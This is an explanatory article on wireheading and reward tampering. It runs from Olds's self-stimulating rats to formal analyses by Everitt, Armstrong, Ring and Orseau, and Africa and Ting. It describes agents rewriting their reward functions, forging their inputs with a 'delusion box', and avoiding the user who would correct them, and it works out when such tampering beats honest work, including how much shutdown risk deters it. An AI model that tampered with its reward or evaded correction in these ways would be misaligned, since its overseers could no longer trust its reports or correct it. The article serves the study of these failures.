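# Wireheading and Reward Tampering in Learning Agents, and Why They Can End Exploration

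## What wireheading is, and the kind of learner it affects

Wireheading is a failure in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A program wireheads when it raises its reward signal by interfering with how the signal is produced, and neglects the task the signal is meant to measure. Many researchers now prefer the term "reward tampering". The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats that could send electric current into their own brains.

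### From rats to machines

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident at McGill University, where he was a postdoctoral fellow from 1953. He meant to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, and first wanted to check whether a rat would seek, avoid or ignore an electric pulse there. In one rat the electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that this rat kept going back to the spot where Olds had last given it a pulse. Before long Olds could steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving a small pulse for each step in the right direction. He then kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. Olds gave the pulse halfway down the right arm, and the rat learned to run that far and stop, never going on to the food.

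Olds and Peter Milner next let the rats control the current themselves. In the experiments reported in Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), each rat had three hours in which pressing a lever sent current to its electrode, followed by half an hour with the current off. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once, according to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, NeuWrite West's summary of the paper. With the electrode in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, rats pressed regularly with no reward other than the current. At some other sites the current made no difference to their pressing, and at others they tried to avoid it.

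In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats with electrodes at the best sites pressed a lever as often as 7,000 times an hour. Rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get from one lever to another, and well-fed rats tolerated far more pain for brain stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours did for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Popular accounts tend to go further. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes some rats pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. But one of Olds's rats, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day and only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours of free access, which looks like ordinary satiation. Rats did starve themselves in experiments that offered food and stimulation together for a limited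 time each day.

*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a later human case, a 1963 experiment by Robert Heath's group at Tulane University in which a 35-year-old man could use a lever and a button to work electrodes in eight of his brain structures. Another man, who had narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks. According to *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, he favoured a button for the septal region, which made him feel good but often impatient and anxious too. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, found that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. For wireheading, it is enough that a signal makes the behaviour before it more frequent, so the analogy with a computer program doesn't depend on whether the signal feels good to it.

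*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the human case nearest to the modern sense of wireheading. The patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the amplitude dial, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She would beg for limits on her access and then demand the device back. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current, whereas the rats only pressed a lever that the experimenters had provided.

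The word came from science fiction. The usual account credits Larry Niven with coining "wirehead" in *Death by Ecstasy*, a 1969 story about people addicted to current through a wire in the brain. The date may be a few years out, because a contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found only "current addiction" in that story and found "wirehead" in a Niven story of 1973. Writers on AI had taken up the problem by 2008. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared a rat that pushes a bar to send current to its reward centre with an artificial agent that acts to raise the reward it observes. The agent could do this with, for example, a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Hibbard added that the parallel is exact only for agents that have a reward signal.

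### A learner that collects reward

A household robot with a vacuum cleaner and an arm is an example of what reinforcement learning calls an *agent*, a system that picks actions, receives observations and adjusts its behaviour towards an objective. Time runs in steps of, say, one minute. At each step the world is in some *state* (where the robot stands, where the dust lies, how full the battery is). The robot takes an *action*, the world enters a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. In this example, it gets one point for each gram of dust that goes into its bin. The standard mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time.

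The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward in the long run, and "the long run" needs a definition. The usual one is the *discounted return*:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot is in the hall, where it can pick up one gram a minute indefinitely. With γ at 0.9, the return from staying is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The kitchen is three minutes away and yields two grams a minute. The return from going there is 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6, so a robot that maximises its return goes. With γ at 0.5, the return is 2 from staying and 0.5 from going, so the robot stays in the hall.

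A *value function*, V(s), gives the robot's average return if it starts in state s and follows a particular policy. Many learning methods estimate this function from experience. A robot with good estimates can choose well by looking only one step ahead. It compares actions by their immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state.

The estimates are only as good as the experience behind them. A robot that has vacuumed the hall a hundred times but never entered the bedroom can estimate the hall's reward well but can only guess at the bedroom's. A learner *exploits* when it takes the action that looks best on its present estimates, and *explores* when it takes an action partly to learn from the outcome. Exploring the bedroom may waste a morning, or it may reveal a source of dust that yields reward every day afterwards. A learner that never explores can get stuck with the first decent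 habit it acquires, while one that explores forever keeps giving up reward it could already collect. A common but crude compromise is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

These definitions don't include the clean floor that the owner wants. The designer has to represent it through the choice of reward, which is where the problems start.

### The reward the designer wants and the number the agent gets

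Textbook models assume that a designer can assign rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and give separate names to things that are usually all called "reward". The *intended reward* is the one the designer wants maximised, and it tracks the real task. For the robot, it depends on how clean the floors are. The *observed reward* is the number the robot receives. The *implemented reward function* is the program, device or learned model that computes the observed reward. In the robot, it is a few lines of code that read a scale under the bin and award a point per gram.

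While the robot vacuums a dusty floor, intended and observed reward rise together. If it then empties its bin onto the rug and vacuums up the same dust, it earns more points, but the floor is no cleaner than before. The scale still weighs correctly, and the code still awards points as the programmer wrote it. This is *reward gaming*, which means scoring highly on a badly chosen reward function without tampering with it.

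Suppose instead that the robot leans on the scale with its arm, or gets into its own software and changes the reward from one point per gram to a thousand. Either way, the robot has stopped the process that produces its reward from working as the designer intended. This is *reward tampering*. Leaning on the scale is an example of input tampering and changing the software is an example of reward-function tampering, which are the two main classes. Everitt and colleagues observe that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment in which its reward is computed. The robot carries both the scale and the code, so it can reach them.

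The distinction between gaming and wireheading matters because they need different remedies. A reward function that matches the real goal can fix gaming. If the robot earned points for clean floor area, it would gain nothing by tipping out the bin. One commenter on an online essay about the definition of wireheading argued that this cure works for every kind of reward hacking, but a better function does not help much if the robot can overwrite it or feed it false readings. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that the remedies "differ fundamentally" and that preventing wireheading takes an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

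### Borderline cases

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. The AI could rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It could also seize the world's barometers and set them all to "high", or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. He does not count filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be disastrous but would actually raise the air pressure everywhere.

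He distinguishes the cases by size. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates some "narrow measurement channel" that is supposed to measure the goal but no longer does so after the manipulation. A counter, a wire, a few officials and the air around some barometers are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, while the carbon dioxide plan works on the same scale as the goal.

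The domes are hard to classify because no equipment is broken. Each barometer accurately shows the high pressure around it, but that pressure no longer indicates the pressure outside the dome. The household robot could do something similar by dropping gravel from a plant pot into its bin. The scale would be accurate, but the added weight would not be dust. One could call this gaming, because the code still awards a point per gram, or tampering, because the weight no longer indicates how much dust the robot has collected. Armstrong accepts that the line is blurred. If the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be true, but Armstrong was discussing what counts as wireheading, not which plans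 an AI would choose.

Armstrong also discusses a real program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle and hit the same targets because this scored more than finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is part of what the game is for and the game contains little else. He would be more willing to say that a player going in circles had captured a narrow channel in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score should reflect how well the whole city is run.

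In all these cases, whether the agent is tampering depends on what its designers intended. Armstrong's earlier post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), describes an AI whose reward depends on whether a human tester presses a button, and which tricks the tester into pressing it. Although this looks like wireheading, the software has done its job if the tester is a meddlesome inspector and the designers wanted only to have the button pressed and the inspector gone. So nobody can identify tampering from the agent's behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of reward-function tampering. Under their definition, an agent tampers when its influence on the reward function violates a condition that the user assumed, often without saying so, such as that the agent would leave the source code alone.

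### How authors use the words

Papers define wireheading differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats it as a subset of reward hacking, specific to tampering with the observation channel. Everitt and colleagues mention an almost opposite use, in which wireheading means tampering with the implemented reward function's code or output, and they classify tampering with its inputs separately. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes both kinds of tampering, describing an agent that seizes its reward signal "and/or sensors". In its demo, one tile of a grid lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the programming language can safely hold, about 10¹⁶. AISafety.info records another sense, in which a powerful AI with the goal of making people happy "wireheads" the people, for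 example with heroin.

From here on, *reward tampering* means that an agent improperly influences the process that produces its observed reward. The agent may influence the reward function, the feedback that updates the function, or the function's inputs. *Wireheading* is the older and looser name for the same failure. Neither term covers reward gaming or what an AI might do to human brains.

### Where exploration comes in

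In Olds's 1958 experiments, the pedal stood where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box's only opening, so rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour even without current. After its first shock, a rat with a well-placed electrode began searching, sniffing in all the corners and handling whatever lay in its path until it hit the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and settled into pressing once or twice a second.

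The rat found the pedal by exploring, and then stopped exploring. It isn't obvious that an artificial agent would need to explore to discover tampering, or that it would stop exploring once it controlled its reward and had nothing left to learn that could raise the number further. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives a reason why some agents might try tampering. A Bayesian agent, which weighs rival models of the world by the evidence for them, may be unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or only on the number that someone enters at a keyboard. It would gain by experimenting with wireheading, because the result would show which model was right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome predicted by any model it takes seriously, would see little value in the experiment. If the household robot only repeats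 what has worked before, it might vacuum the hall for years without ever putting its arm on the scale.

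## The ways an agent can interfere with its own reward

The household robot could interfere with its reward in several places besides the scale. Dust drops into the bin and presses on the scale, the scale sends a reading to the robot's computer, a few lines of code turn the reading into points, and the learning program reads the points from memory and adjusts the policy. Besides leaning on the scale or rewriting the code, the robot could send a false reading down the cable or overwrite the number in memory. If the owner sometimes corrects the code after finding dust on the rug, the robot could also try to influence the owner.

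Textbook models leave out this kind of interference because they treat reward as an input from the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that some physical thing, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even the score of a board game. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could reach that thing and give itself a high score "by fiat".

### What the agent can change

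Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by what the agent changes. In *reward-function tampering*, it changes the implemented reward function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about the same work, gives the example of Super Mario. Some versions of the game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that learned such a sequence could in principle redefine the score.

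In *reward modelling*, people judge samples of the agent's behaviour and a model trained on their judgements computes the reward, so designers don't have to write the reward function in advance. This helps against reward gaming, since the user can mark down a strategy that scores well but does no good. However, it also lets the agent change the reward function by influencing the people who give feedback. The agent might stop the user from giving feedback while it keeps exploiting a flaw in the reward function, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its observed reward. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues treated this feedback tampering as a separate class. Their 2021 revision includes it in reward-function tampering and uses a single rule for how the function changes, whether the user or the agent causes the change.

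*Input tampering* changes the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Another agent might glue a picture in front of its camera. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering, and a sensible reward function has to allow for it. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with its inputs when it changes the relationship between those inputs and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range that the designer intended.

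Input tampering and gaming are less distinct than their names suggest. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as one variety of gaming, because the reward function still runs as written but receives false input. Other gaming involves no false input, as when the household robot empties its bin and vacuums up the same dust.

### Causal influence diagrams

To work out which of these changes an agent would have a reason to make, Everitt and colleagues draw the reward process as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with three types of node. Round *chance nodes* stand for facts and events, such as how much dust is on the floor. Square *decision nodes* stand for the agent's actions. Diamond-shaped *utility nodes* stand for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, here its rewards.

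A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Dotted arrows run into decision nodes and show what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so a process that runs over time needs new nodes at every step, such as S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the state and A₁ and A₂ for the actions.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to influence a node X if it has a reason to influence X as a means to reward. This is possible only if a directed path runs from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward, because the agent can affect only what is downstream of its decisions and can gain only by affecting something upstream of a reward.

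Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a precise version of this rule for diagrams with a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. In one of their examples, a program picks posts to show to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the reward. The program might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Suppose the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the path is gone because the opinions no longer affect the reward.

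Their formal definition uses a thought experiment. Let U be the agent's total utility under an optimal policy, and let d be some other decision it could have made. Now give X the value it would have had under d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made, and call the resulting utility U(X_d). The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

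E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E stands for the expected value. In the example, d might be a bland post. One keeps the post that the program really showed, gives the user the opinions that the bland post would have produced, and asks whether the expected number of clicks changes. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, the swap can't make a difference, because either d does not affect X or X does not affect utility.

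If there is a path, however, the theorem guarantees only that *some* set of probabilities and rewards that fits the diagram would create an incentive. The actual numbers may not. If the household robot's code already awarded the maximum number of points in every state, rewriting it would gain the robot nothing, even though the diagram would be the same. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, and it doesn't show how strong an incentive would be.

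Even the negative result depends on the diagram including every arrow. If the designer forgets that the robot's arm can reach the scale, the diagram will wrongly rule out an instrumental goal to lean on the scale. Everitt and colleagues mostly use one diagram for both the real world and the agent's beliefs about it, because they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to eventually learn how the relevant parts of the world interact. A less capable robot might lack that goal only because it has not worked out what the scale does.

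An agent can also damage its reward process without any incentive to do so. The robot may knock its scale loose while reaching for dust under the sofa. *Agent Incentives* excludes side effects like this from its definition, even if every optimal policy would produce them.

A robot may have good reason to wipe its camera lens, because a clearer image leads to better actions later. This path from lens to reward follows a dotted arrow into the robot's later decisions, and anything the robot gains along it comes from better information. In their 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues speak of a tampering incentive only if a path reaches the reward without passing through the agent's later actions. Such a path exists if the camera also feeds the reward function. The robot could then gain by gluing a picture over the lens, but it would partly blind itself, which weakens the incentive. Giving the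 reward function its own camera could strengthen the incentive, since the robot could cover that camera and still see where it was going.

### A reward function that can change

The standard decision process has one reward function that never changes. Everitt and colleagues add a variable for its settings, written Θ (theta). Θ_t stands for the settings of the implemented reward function at step t, and Θ_* for the settings that the designer intends. In the household robot's case, Θ_t might be the number of points per gram of dust. The two kinds of reward are then

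observed reward: R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward: R*_t = R(S_t; Θ_*)

Both formulas apply to the same state of the world, S_t, and differ only in their settings. Another rule, P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ_*, S_t, A_t), gives the probability of each possible new setting. It depends on the intended settings, Θ_*, because a user who corrects the function tries to bring it closer to them, and on the action, A_t, because the agent may also be able to change the function. The last component is a list of the state-action pairs that meet the user's conditions.

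In the diagram of this process, the first action can affect the next reward in two ways. The agent can change the state of the world that the reward function scores (A₁ → S₂ → R₂), or it can change the function's settings and so what it rewards (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). Usually only the first path helps the user, who benefits from the state of the world and rarely from the settings. But an ordinary reward maximiser adds up its observed rewards, each determined by the settings in force at that step, so its objective doesn't favour either path. Agents that judge the future by their present reward function, or that try to learn the intended one, have different diagrams.

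The model treats the intended task, Θ_*, as fixed, so it has no arrow from the agent's actions to Θ_* and does not cover agents that change what people want.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves from tile to tile. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds, as in the puzzle game Sokoban, and is meant to bring diamonds but not rocks to a goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

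The version with a changeable reward function has one diamond and two rocks on a board five tiles wide and five tiles high. The goal area is at the top right. The agent starts in the top row, with a wall on its right and a tile representing the user directly below. Two more tiles, at the lower left, hold the parameters of the reward function. The agent can walk over the user tile and the parameter tiles, but not through the wall. The observed reward at each step is

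R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either −1 or +1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. The parameters start out reversed, so the function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user tile corrects this by setting the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1. The user requires that the agent not walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

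The formula gives the most that the agent can collect per step under each setting, assuming that the goal area has room for all three objects:

| Setting | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| After the user's correction | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| After tampering | +1 | +1 | One diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |

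An ordinary reward maximiser therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. If it walks around the user, the rock parameter is already +1 and it only has to flip the diamond parameter. If it passes through the user tile, the correction sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the agent then flips the rock parameter back. The detour delays the first reward, but in a long enough episode an extra point at every step makes up for the delay. The user ends up with a goal area worse than an empty one, whose intended reward would be 0.

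The middle row also shows why such an agent might avoid the user even if it couldn't reach the parameter tiles. The correction would cut the agent's best observed reward from 2 to 1.

This counts as tampering only because the designer has labelled those two tiles as the reward function and put them off limits. A standard Markov decision process has no such labels. Without them, the board is an ordinary puzzle with two switches, and flipping the switches is a clever way to solve it.

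An earlier variant let the agent change the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game "Baba Is You". There were more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could earn the most by pushing the word "reward" to make rocks count and then gathering them. Everitt and colleagues reported in their blog post that a standard learning agent quickly discovered this. It collected more reward than an agent that judged plans by the present reward function, but did much worse at gathering diamonds. The experiment confirms that the incentive can shape what a real learner does, although the small board made the strategy easy to find.

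Everitt and colleagues also have a version for input tampering, in which the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view and another adds a fake rock. These fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and adding a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by returning to the diamond tile until all four visible tiles show diamonds and then going to look at the goal area, without having to touch the real diamond.

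### A classification by the agent's parts

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, also use causal diagrams, but they trace the reward process further into the agent. They start from AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that weighs all computable environments by simplicity and maximises expected reward. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with the world but cannot touch its own parts. A *partially embedded* agent can affect some of them, and Majha and colleagues list six:

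| Part | What the agent does to it | Class in Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replaces the number with the maximum | No separate class |
| Reward function | Makes every state earn the maximum | Reward-function tampering |
| Observation signal | Replaces what it observes with the most rewarding observation | Input tampering |
| Observation function | Makes every state produce that observation | Input tampering |
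| Belief | Writes the most rewarding belief into memory | No separate class |
| Belief update | Makes all evidence support that belief | No separate class |

An agent has a reason to use only some of these methods, depending on what determines its reward. If reward depends directly on the true state of the world, the agent gains nothing by deceiving its own sensors. Majha and colleagues think it more realistic that reward depends on what the agent observes. In that case, a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

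The designer might then base the reward on the robot's beliefs. Closing its eyes would no longer help the robot unless that made it believe the dirt was gone. Everitt and colleagues discuss belief-based reward as a conditional remedy for input tampering. In the scheme of Majha and colleagues, it creates two more ways to tamper, because a robot that can find its beliefs in memory could insert the belief that the floor is spotless. They leave open whether perfect Bayesian updating would remove the incentive. Their example suggests that it would not, since a robot could reason perfectly from the evidence and still edit the result.

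They tested the first four routes in *AIXIjs* by changing what its special tile did to the agent. The boards ranged from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. In each version, the agent went for the tile if its planner looked far enough ahead, though agents with less computing power sometimes missed it. All the agents knew the layout from the start, except for the position of the ordinary reward source. The results therefore support the diagrams' predictions about planning, but they show little about how an agent would find such a tile. The two routes through beliefs were not tested and remained theoretical.

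The deeper disagreement is over what counts as tampering. Majha and colleagues compare the policies of an agent that can reach its own parts with those of an agent that can't. They call the first agent *wirehead-vulnerable* if the two sets of policies differ in every environment except those they define as too simple, and *strongly* vulnerable if the sets share no policies. They admit they don't know how to tell the two grades apart reliably.

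An advantage of this definition is that people can apply it without knowing what the designer intended. But it counts any action on the agent's own parts as wireheading, including repairs. Majha and colleagues concede that it may wrongly include agents that correct human mistakes, for example by improving the way they collect observations. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, an agent that walks onto the user tile changes its reward function, so it wireheads by their definition, even though the designer wants it to take that step. Everitt and colleagues would call the same step a correction by the user.

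The six routes leave out human feedback because Majha and colleagues assume that people write the reward function before launch and do not update it afterwards. This is a serious gap for systems that people train by judging their behaviour. Everitt and colleagues, however, do not distinguish changing the reward function from changing the number it produces. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, puts changes to the number in their own class and reserves the word "wireheading" for them, with setting the reward register as an example.

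Majha and colleagues trace all six routes to the agent's being part of the world it acts on, which the post also disputes. According to the post, this explains tampering with the function or the signal, but input tampering can occur whenever the reward function has access to only part of the world. For example, a robot whose computer is behind a locked door could still hang a picture in front of a camera. Majha and colleagues conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designer's is either wireheading or the exploitation of a badly designed reward function. The picture is hard to place in either category, because the robot can hang it without access to its own code, and a better reward function that relied on the same camera would still receive the misleading image.

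## Why a reward-maximising agent would take control of its inputs

A robot that hangs a picture in front of its camera controls one of its inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined agents that could control all their inputs, and asked which kinds would do so.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world itself, which produces a true observation at every step. The other part is the delusion box, which turns the true observation into the one the agent receives:

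oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

Here oᵉₜ is the true observation at step t, oₜ is the one the agent receives, and dₜ is a function the agent writes. Every action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. If the household robot had such a box, it could replace the camera's image of a dusty hall with one of a clean hall, the scale's reading with a higher one, or both.

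Ring and Orseau's assumptions about the box strongly favour the agent. The box works at every step and can produce any observation, and nothing in the inner environment can read the box's program. They also assume that the agent has explored until it is as sure of the box as their arguments require, so their results concern what an agent would do with a box it had already found.

Everitt and Hutter use a narrower version in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where the function alters only the reward. In their example, a chess judge awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and this reward passes through a "self-delusion" function before reaching the agent. The function is part of the state of the world. If the agent modified its reward sensor to always report 1, the function would become one that returns 1 whatever the judge decides.

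### The reward maximiser

Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of the ideal agent AIXI. They differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to later steps. The reward maximiser receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximises the total over a fixed number of future steps.

It will obviously use a box that it is sure of, because it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. The calculation is more interesting when the agent is unsure. Let p be its credence, or degree of belief, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Per step, its prospects are

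using the box: at least p × 1

not using it: at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1

The first line assumes that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing. The second assumes that an agent that leaves the box alone gets perfect reward if there is no box. Even on these assumptions, which favour leaving the box alone as much as possible, the agent prefers to use it when p > pr + 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p gives

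p > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will use it by the time its credence passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The threshold is higher for an agent that is already doing well because it has less to gain from the box.

These thresholds are upper limits, and a real agent could have a reason to try the box much sooner. Suppose trying the box when there isn't one reduces the reward by an average of c per step, instead of eliminating it. The same algebra then gives p > c/(c + 1 − r), which is Ring and Orseau's condition when c is 1. With r at 0.9, lowering c from 1 to 0.01 reduces the threshold from 0.91 to about 0.09.

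### Agents that pursue goals or predictions

Replacing reward with a goal doesn't remove the problem, at least if the agent judges success by its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so.

Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal has length n, and that producing such a sequence by honest means takes l steps. With the box, the agent can expect at least p × 2⁻ⁿ. Without it, the agent can expect at most 2⁻ˡ. It therefore uses the box no later than when

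p > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ

If the robot's goal is to see a clean hall, a clean kitchen and a clean bedroom, it could forge those three observations in three steps. If cleaning the rooms takes 13 steps, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰, so a credence of about one in a thousand is enough. If cleaning takes four steps, the threshold is one half. If cleaning is as quick as forgery, the condition can never hold, because no credence exceeds 1. These thresholds can be much lower than the reward maximiser's because the discount is steep, and each extra step that cleaning takes halves the value of the agent's goal.

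The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining weight in its beliefs. An agent that gives the true environment an initial weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰ may make about 100 errors before learning it. But it can learn much sooner that *some* box exists. If environments with a box start with a combined weight of 1/8, about three errors are enough. Once these environments hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce something predictable, such as endless zeros, and never makes another error.

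The prediction-seeker has to blind itself to make its observations predictable, since any true observation could surprise it. The goal-seeker also has to replace what it sees with what it wants to see. The reward maximiser only has to forge its reward signal, and can still watch the world through its other observations. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the delusion box to human drug use, but point out that, unlike a human user, it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. They think the other two agents resemble human users more closely. Their fourth agent, whose utility is what it learns, has no lasting use for the box.

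Ring and Orseau present these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Given its assumptions, the argument about the reward maximiser is hard to fault, since nothing can beat a box that always gives the maximum reward. It is still an open question how many real opportunities to tamper are as good as that box.

### When tampering beats every honest action

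Africa and Ting reduce the case for tampering to a short lemma in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees observations instead of the full state of the world. The implemented reward function computes a reward between 0 and 1 from the observation. A *task action*, such as vacuuming, affects the observation only by changing the state of the world, while a *tampering action* affects the observation directly.

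The lemma has three assumptions:

1. Some tampering action gives an expected observed reward of 1, the maximum, in every state.
2. No task action gives an expected observed reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.
3. The tampering action is available in every state.

An agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better. Now suppose the agent takes one task action and behaves as well as possible afterwards. It gets at most r_task for that action and at most γ/(1 − γ) from then on. The difference in favour of tampering is at least

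1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task

which is more than 0. With γ at 0.9 and r_task at 0.8, tampering is worth 10 and starting with a task action at most 9.8. The discount factor drops out of the difference, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward should tamper.

Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward. They also tested this setup in training. The model gets the most reward by always giving itself full marks. Nonsense then earns as much as a good answer, so the reward no longer gives the model a reason to prefer either. The lemma therefore doesn't imply that the model will write bad answers.

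The first assumption is stronger than the proof needs. If tampering gave a reward of only 0.9 in every state and task actions never gave more than 0.8, the same proof would work with 0.9 in place of 1. But if tampering gave 0.6, the agent would get more from a task action whenever one gave 0.8. A robot that could get only a weak reading by leaning on its scale might vacuum while the hall was dusty and lean on the scale once the dust was gone.

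The second and third rows of the table below show what happens if tampering gives the maximum reward but takes preparation, or may lead people to switch the agent off. All three rows assume that honest work gives a reward of 0.8 at every step.

| Change to the lemma | Tampering pays if | With γ = 0.9 | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering yields m per step instead of 1 | m > 0.8 | m above 0.8 | m above 0.8 |
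| The agent must first spend k steps without reward | γᵏ > 0.8 | At most 2 steps | At most 22 steps |
| After each step of tampering, people switch the agent off with probability q | 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)) > 0.8/(1 − γ) | q below about 2.8% | q below about 0.25% |

The preparation might involve breaking into a computer or, if the agent can tamper only in certain places, getting to one of them. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, will accept much more preparation. But it also has more future reward to lose, so a smaller risk of being switched off is enough to deter it. The lemma leaves out this risk because it assumes that tampering is available and gives the maximum reward in every state, which excludes any state where people have noticed the tampering and stopped it.

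### Two explanations for the same reward

An agent can act on any of these calculations only if it knows that it can tamper. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to find out whether it can. Cohen explained the argument's six assumptions and answered objections to them in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

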